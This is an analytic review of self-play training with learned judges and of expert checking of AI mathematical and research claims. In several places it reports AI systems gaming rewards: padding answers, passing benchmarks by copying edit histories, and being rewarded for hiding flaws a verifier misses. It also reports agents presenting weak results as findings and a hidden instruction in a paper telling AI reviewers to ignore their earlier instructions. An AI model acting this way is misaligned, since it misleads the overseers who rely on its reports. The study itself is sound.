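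Some of these games degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when the user had not asked for code. To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score to both players' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model awards up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a helpful answer, so the challenger no longer gains from writing nonsense.

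GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. Ties count separately, so a model matched against itself would win a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9%, and self-play after that training raised the figure to 43.1%.

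The result depended heavily on the reward model. With the older one, which had encouraged Python, the reward rose under every training method but the AlpacaEval scores did not. Kuba and colleagues got their gains after switching to a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They could distinguish the two reward models only because they had an outside measure, AlpacaEval, which is itself scored by another language model.

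### Preferences built from hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without a judge. Their challenger writes a task together with a short hint. The solver answers once without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the hint is present:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with it)

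If the hint lowers the typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is about 0.22. The challenger's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated tasks. The solver then writes a second answer using the hint and trains to prefer it to the first.

But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not how much it improves it. A confident false hint can make a good answer worse and still produce as large a δ as a useful hint. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because those hints may give away the solution. They also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, but it weakens as more of the preferred answers are worse than the ones they are paired with.

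The gains were modest. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval, the only open-ended measure of the seven, fell from 8.9% to 8.5% for the Qwen model and rose from 24.1% to 27.9% for the Llama model. The Qwen model's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME competition problems, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although only about a tenth of its training pairs were about mathematics.

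### Rubrics from documents the solver cannot see

A judge can also have information that the solver lacks. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the same document and writes a list of criteria, often about specific dates, amounts and names. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. An answer that meets six of ten criteria scores 0.6. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is 0.5, which discourages trivial or impossible tasks.

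This judge can check an answer against a source instead of rating how plausible it sounds. But it checks only the points its criteria mention, so a false claim about anything else doesn't lower the solver's score.

Three iterations of self-play raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks from 37.7 to 43.1. By comparison, training on about 9,000 prepared tasks, with rubrics from stronger models, produced an average of 41.5. Kwan and colleagues continued the self-play run to six iterations and reached 44.8, though the last iteration added only 0.4.

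Two safeguards were essential. The first lowers the reward for very long answers. Without it, the judge favoured longer answers, so the solver cut its reasoning short to make room for them, and the average score fell to 32.8, well below the starting model's. The second rejects tasks that are ambiguous or unrelated to the document. Without it, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks and the average fell to 37.4. In both cases the scores looked normal through the second iteration and dropped in the third, so a two-iteration experiment would have missed the problem.

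The quality of the criteria mattered more than the quality of the grading. Varying the size of the model that applied the criteria from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the small model often left out specific facts, and any answer on the right topic could pass.

A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored the open-ended benchmarks. Short factual questions with known answers provide better evidence that the solver's answers became more accurate. On seven sets of these questions, Qwen3-8B improved from 54.0% to 61.8%. Some of this gain came from learning to use the search tool, which happened in the first iteration, but accuracy also rose from 58.1% to 61.8% between the first and third iterations.

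### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frozen judge limits self-play because the solver eventually learns every distinction the judge can make. Its system updates three models in turn.

The challenger first trains for five steps. It writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, with a deduction for tasks that resemble others in the batch.

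The challenger then writes a larger pool of tasks, and the system keeps those on which the judge's scores vary most, because the solver would learn nothing from identical scores. The solver trains on these tasks for 15 steps, using GRPO with the judge's scores as the reward.

The judge trains last, for eight steps, on pairs of answers to new tasks. It learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. If the judge's own scores determined which answer was preferred, training would only reinforce its errors, so J-Zero derives the preferences from how the answers were produced:

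- Role labels prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's answer to the same task. The solver has trained to answer well, while the challenger has trained only to write difficult tasks.
- Subtask labels prefer an answer assembled from parts to one written in a single attempt. The challenger divides the task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results.

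For a week's family trip to Paris, for example, the subtasks covered transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary.

### Were J-Zero's labels right?

Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. They showed each pair in both orders and left out ties. Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the role labels at first and about 66% later. They attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models struggle and their answers are closer in quality.

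The subtask labels were mostly wrong at first. Claude preferred the assembled answer in 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration, and in fewer than half until the fourth. The figure later reached 70% to 80%, presumably because the solver had become good enough at the subtasks. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so its first training labels were barely more accurate than chance, with about 55% correct by Claude's verdicts.

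Neither kind of label uses the judge's scores directly, but the role labels depend on them indirectly because the solver was trained to maximise them. If the solver had learned to cite invented theorems because the judge scored them highly, its answers would contain more of them than the challenger's, and the role labels would train the judge to score them even higher. The subtask labels avoid this problem only if dividing a task makes invented theorems less common. Claude's verdicts might reveal this drift, unless the invented theorems also fooled Claude.

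Some evidence suggests that the judge didn't drift in this way. On RM-Bench, a separate set of labelled answer pairs, its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. Almost all of the gain came from pairs in which the better answer was the plainer one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. The judge seems to have become less dependent on polish, but RM-Bench is a fixed set, so it can't contain tricks that only this solver discovered.

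### How much the co-trained judge added

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base with judges of two sizes. The open-ended column averages three benchmarks. The other column averages tests with checkable answers in mathematics, general reasoning and following explicit instructions.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended tasks | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 44.91 |
| Frozen 8B judge | 16.37 | 52.72 |
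| Co-trained 8B judge | 20.81 | 54.38 |
| Frozen 3B judge | 19.58 | 52.06 |
| Co-trained 3B judge | 22.33 | 52.62 |

With the 8B judge, scores rose throughout the ten iterations. With the frozen version, they rose at a similar rate for three iterations and then levelled off, but the total gain was still 60% as large on open-ended tasks and 82% as large on checkable tasks.

Co-training helped at both sizes, but the results fit poorly with the idea that the judge's ability limits performance. The frozen 3B judge led to an open-ended score 3.2 points higher than the frozen 8B judge did, a larger difference than the 2.75-point gain from co-training the 3B judge. Chu and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

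With a frozen judge, SCOPE's solver was still improving after 120 training steps, whereas J-Zero's levelled off after about 45. The two experiments used different models, tasks and benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. One plausible explanation is that SCOPE's judge received new information with every document, while J-Zero's had only what it had learned in training.

Although J-Zero is described as a "zero data" method, and its challenger and solver receive no outside tasks or answers, its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences that people and AI systems had curated. Much of the improvement may come from transferring those preferences to a base model, meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has had that training, the open-ended average rose only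 from 16.97 to 17.32.

Language models scored all three open-ended benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B judged AlpacaEval and the harder part of Arena-Hard, and Gemma-4-31B judged the creative writing. The AlpacaEval score rose from 6.2% to 28.6%, which accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in the average.

Scores on open-ended tasks can depend heavily on the experimental setup. Huang and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B-Base at 8.9% on AlpacaEval before G-Zero training and 8.5% after it. When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero on the same base model for comparison, with a different model judging AlpacaEval, the score rose from 12.9% to 18.4%. Their training settings may also have differed, but that would not explain why the scores differed before training.

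### Written proofs as a middle case

Written mathematical proofs fall between games and open-ended tasks in how easily they can be checked. No program can check an ordinary written proof the way Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, but everything needed to check it is on the page, and experts can usually agree on whether it is valid.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from 17,503 contest problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, or 0 if fatally flawed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list the issues in a proof and predict the experts' score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', provided it used the required format.

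Under this reward, a verifier could score a flawed proof correctly while citing a flaw that it had invented. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became its accuracy score multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw could cancel the reward for a correct score. The average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those grades, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate than before.

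The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment earns credit for matching the verifier's score and for criticisms that the meta-verifier accepts, so the formula rewards reporting an error only if the verifier also finds it. If a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier finds, a generator that reports the flaw can earn 0.24, while one that rates the proof as perfect earns nothing. If the verifier misses the flaw, a generator that rates the proof as perfect can earn the full 1, while one that correctly scores it 0 earns only 0.76.

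As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times. When an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier voted several times on whether it was real. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no problem was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if the verifier can't recognise a flaw, repeating the analysis won't reveal it, and the proof enters the training set labelled as valid.

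For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others it had usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

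This is the strongest evidence so far that a policy can train against a learned judge on written arguments and improve at the real task. The experts' grades did not depend on the verifier, but the experts were not necessarily independent of DeepSeek. The paper doesn't name the graders of the contest proofs, and DeepSeek's own experts graded another 60 problems. Other comparisons in the paper are weaker evidence. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own final verifier did the scoring, and it was the only one of the three models trained to satisfy that kind of verifier.

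DeepSeek's judge also had more outside help than J-Zero's. Experts labelled proofs and criticisms before the automated rounds began, and could still inspect the labels afterwards.

### Critics trained against deceivers

Another way to keep a judge's training difficult is to have a second model try to fool it. An early example is the prover–verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues published in 2024, in which a strong model writes solutions for a weaker verifier to score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues write in *SPC* (NeurIPS 2025) that the game was meant to make the strong model's solutions easier to follow, and that this reduced performance somewhat.

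SPC (Self-Play Critic) applies the idea to single steps of a mathematical solution. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step to contain a subtle error, and a critic decides whether the step is right. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1. The generator and critic start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, after some initial training on steps labelled by people.

The sneaky generator could also win by writing a harmless step that the critic correctly accepts. To check that an altered step is wrong, Chen and colleagues run rollouts from both it and the original step. They count the altered step as wrong only if rollouts from the original reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and rollouts from the altered step never do. This test excludes many real errors that a model would notice and repair, but it makes the remaining labels more reliable.

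After two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on another set of human-labelled steps. The game therefore improved the critic on errors that the sneaky generator had not written. Other models also solved more problems when they used the critic's judgments to decide when to abandon a faulty step.

The critic's opponent learns to exploit the critic's current weaknesses, much like the programs that attacked KataGo, and the rollouts supply a label that neither player controls. Those labels require problems with known answers. In an open domain, the opponent could still write misleading claims, but the system would need another way to establish that they were false.

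### Why correctness rose in some runs and not in others

These gains seem to conflict with Zhou's experiment, in which the judge accepted more and more answers while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The table compares results on questions with known answers, which none of these runs used for reward.

| Run | Source of the reward | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| G-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | Answers with and without a hint | 7.2% to 12.4% (AIME 2025) |
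| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | Frozen judge with documents | 54.0% to 61.8% (short factual questions) |
| J-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Co-trained judge | 44.3% to 51.2% (seven mathematics tests) |
| Zhou, Qwen3-4B | The policy's own verdicts | 20.9% to 20.2% (school arithmetic) |

One explanation is that Zhou's policy, with its reasoning turned off, had little room to improve even when it trained on the known answers. G-Zero and J-Zero started from base models that probably had abilities they rarely used. A judge that merely favors complete, orderly answers could bring out those abilities even if it is poor at detecting errors. J-Zero's small gains with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fit this explanation, though that model also differs in size and family.

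The judges also had different information. Zhou's judge was the same model as the policy and saw only the question and the answer. SCOPE's judge had a source document, DeepSeek's verifier had learned from experts' scores, and SPC's critic had labels based on known answers. J-Zero's judge had already been trained on preferences. If this difference in information is what matters, co-training will help only to the extent that it gives the judge information it lacked.

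There may also be no conflict. Suppose a solver's accuracy rises from 30% to 40% while its judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%. A benchmark would show an improvement, and an audit like Zhou's would show that the judge had become much less reliable. J-Zero's evaluation can't distinguish this case from one in which the judge stayed reliable, because it tested the judge on a fixed set of pairs and not on the solver's own wrong answers. The judge's training labels also indicate only which of two answers is better, and both may be false.

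An experiment could separate these explanations by running J-Zero's loop on difficult problems whose answers the researchers know but keep out of the self-play training. The solver should be an instruction-trained model that reasons freely and still fails most of the problems, so that neither a suppressed ability nor an untrained base model could account for the result. One group of runs would use a frozen judge and another a co-trained judge. In half of each group, the judge would see a source document that the solver can't. A further group, trained on the known answers, would show how much improvement was possible.

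After every iteration, the researchers would measure the solver's true accuracy and the share of its current wrong answers that the judge scores above a threshold fixed in advance. About 300 wrong answers per iteration would usually be enough to detect a rise in that share from 20% to 30%. If co-training works as Chu and colleagues propose, the share should rise with the frozen judge and stay low with the co-trained one, even without documents. If it stays low only when the judge has a document, the benefit comes from the information in the document. If it rises in every group while accuracy also improves, the solver is learning despite the judge's errors, and those gains should stop once it has used up the abilities it started with.

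The runs should last at least ten iterations, since SCOPE's failures appeared only in the third iteration and J-Zero's frozen judge kept pace until then. They would also need several random seeds, because J-Zero's judges differed by only a few points.

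## AI claims in research, checked afterwards by experts or proof software

In research, nobody has the answers in advance, so someone has to check an AI system's claims after it produces them. Most cases so far come from mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid and a proof assistant can sometimes settle the question.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 that the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team could not have graded answers to all 700, so they used Aletheia's learned verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, to choose which answers people would read.

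The verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant fields quickly narrowed the list to 27, and specialists examined those closely. The final tally was:

| Verdict on the accepted answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
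| Correct and apparently new | 5 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were wrong. The verifier's false-positive rate is a different figure, because it also depends on how many wrong answers the verifier rejected. Nobody graded the other 488 problems, but the rate must be at least about 22%. It was 22% (137 of 625) if Aletheia's final answer to every one of those problems was wrong, and higher if some answers were right or Aletheia gave none.

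This calculation counts one answer per problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Aletheia as an agent that generates, verifies and revises its proofs, so the verifier may have rejected several drafts before accepting one. The verifier's false-positive rate per draft could then be well below 22%, because repeated attempts give wrong proofs more chances to pass.

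The verifier was still useful. It left the team with 70% fewer answers to read, and 32% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with about 9% of all Aletheia's answers if every rejected one was wrong. But it wasn't accurate enough to replace human checking, because a policy trained on the accepted answers would have learned from about two wrong proofs for every right one.

The 50 correct answers to the wrong question were a separate issue. Some technical terms have more than one valid definition, and Aletheia had not been given the conventions that Bloom's site uses. Other problems were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing, which made them too easy. Aletheia solved problem 75 exactly as Erdős had printed it, and that version was non-trivial. Outside experts then explained that he had meant something else, which a proof assistant would not have caught.

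The slowest step was searching the literature. At one point, Feng and colleagues counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts investigated further. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing. Mistaking published solutions for new ones had also embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

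Three of Aletheia's five new solutions answered only part of a problem, and one of the two complete solutions followed immediately from known results. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five merited a research paper on its own, though one later led to a paper written with mathematicians. They called their count an upper bound on novelty. Liu puts the number of solved problems at four.

DeepMind was reporting on its own system, but it followed the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao and published the failures along with the successes. If it had published only the 13 good results and left out the 137 flawed answers, readers would have learned almost nothing about the verifier.

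A smaller test, First Proof, avoided some of the selection. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, which they had already proved. Because they chose the problems beforehand, failures counted as well as successes. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the model's proofs correct, while a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Ten problems are too few to show which system is better.

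### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

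The company's previous large release, in August, was easier to assess. It had ten results, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model also wrote a formal proof of each in Lean. In October, Lean proofs covered only about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A company representative said that about half of the manuscripts had been released without full verification, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports.

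The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs and corrected claims among the changes. OpenAI says an internal audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae's later article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have caught the error before release by waiting a day.

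Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that share depends on how much had been checked as well as on how many errors there were. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 families, but to extract reusable methods, not to certify the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

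Poor writing slows the checking. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the response described the result as "a serious hallucination". This was one informal query, and nobody has yet established whether the response was right.

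The most critical review so far came from another AI system, OSVerify, which uses one agent to propose errors in a proof and a second to decide whether they are real. Liu reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. Liu is part of the group that built OSVerify, so this too is a developer's account. Even so, only 17 of the 722 manuscripts had been corrected, while OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven preprints, which suggests that most of the release had received little scrutiny.

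Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. That list would show how often the model succeeds, but measuring how often it claims a false proof would also require the failed attempts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. If the model instead made many attempts at each problem, convincing mistakes had more chances to get through.

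Some AI results are much easier to verify. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says, roughly, that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map. Alpöge gave an explicit map that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Liu reports that others verified it in Isabelle, a proof assistant, within a day. Like the factors of 8,633, the counterexample can be checked without understanding how the model found it.

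### AI research graded by the authors of the original papers

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the two papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

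Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. The original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

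The agents also had to send their drafts for review to another copy of the model and to outside AI tools. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own review process never accepted a draft, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their findings when they should have redesigned the research. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and they finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

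This is encouraging for learned judges, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have had the same record. A fairer test would have the same AI reviewers judge a mix of the agents' drafts and good papers on the same questions. Accurate criticism is also not enough for training, since GRPO provides no training signal when all the scores are identical. The reviewer would have to recognise which of two bad drafts was closer to a good one.

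Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Both companies have released stronger models since.

Submitting AI-written papers to ordinary peer review would produce more cases, but the verdicts would be less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees separately review a set of that year's papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

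### AI reviewers and real papers

More papers now need review. The main preprint server received 284,486 submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models. The report also tests AI review on mathematics papers, and notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless misprints, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. In OpenAI's release, for example, a single wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

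AI judges missed many of the known errors in the corrected preprints described earlier, even with repeated attempts. One of Liu's cases also shows how little repetition can help. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed a draft on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, in a total of twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found one, although it was running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only once in about 4,000 cases. The reviewers probably shared a blind spot, or the error was very hard to find. This is a single case that Liu chose to illustrate the tool's strengths.

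When an AI reviewer reports an error, it is often right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined all 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge compared the proof with a more extensive human one and objected to a missing case that the statement did not require. This ratio measures false alarms but not missed errors, which matter more when a judge decides what to accept.

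Human authors have begun to exploit AI reviewers deliberately. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on a journal paper, since retracted, with a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to ignore their earlier instructions and write a favourable review. Nick Brown, who had been looking for such prompts, found the instruction in a figure in a preprint, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The small policy that praised its own refusals learned a similar trick through training.

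### Mistakes in exact checkers

The weak point of a Lean proof is the translation of the theorem into Lean's language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from a leading journal, with statements translated and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the dataset and found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers. For another seven, they found that the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers reviewed these findings before correcting the dataset.

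A larger public collection, FormalConjectures, has needed 511 corrections of this kind for 3,604 statements, or about one for every seven. A learned judge can help an exact judge here by reporting possible mistranslations, which people can check much faster than they can find them on their own.

The translation matters more as proofs grow too long to read. Liu records that on 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as a Lean formalisation reportedly 17 million lines long with a short explanatory note. Nobody can check a proof that long line by line, so readers have to rely on Lean for the inferences and examine the final statement and its definitions themselves. Mathematicians have already disputed whether the Lean statement of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, matches the informal one.

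Lean also can't check whether a result is new or properly credits earlier work. All ten results in OpenAI's August release had Lean proofs, but Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Software tests have more ordinary faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. One reason it gave, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was contamination, meaning that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

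Another reason was faulty tasks. According to a summary by Useful Machines, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. This is sensible for finding tests that reject correct programs, but tests that accept faulty programs would mostly be among the tasks o3 seemed to solve. DeepMind's study of Aletheia has the opposite gap, since people graded only the answers that the verifier accepted and would have missed any correct answers it rejected. Grading a random sample of both accepted and rejected work would let researchers estimate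 both kinds of error.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, that figure refers to the 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen, which a model could only guess or remember.

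The benchmark also credited models for tasks they had not solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied the solutions from the projects' edit histories. The copied programs were correct and passed the tests.
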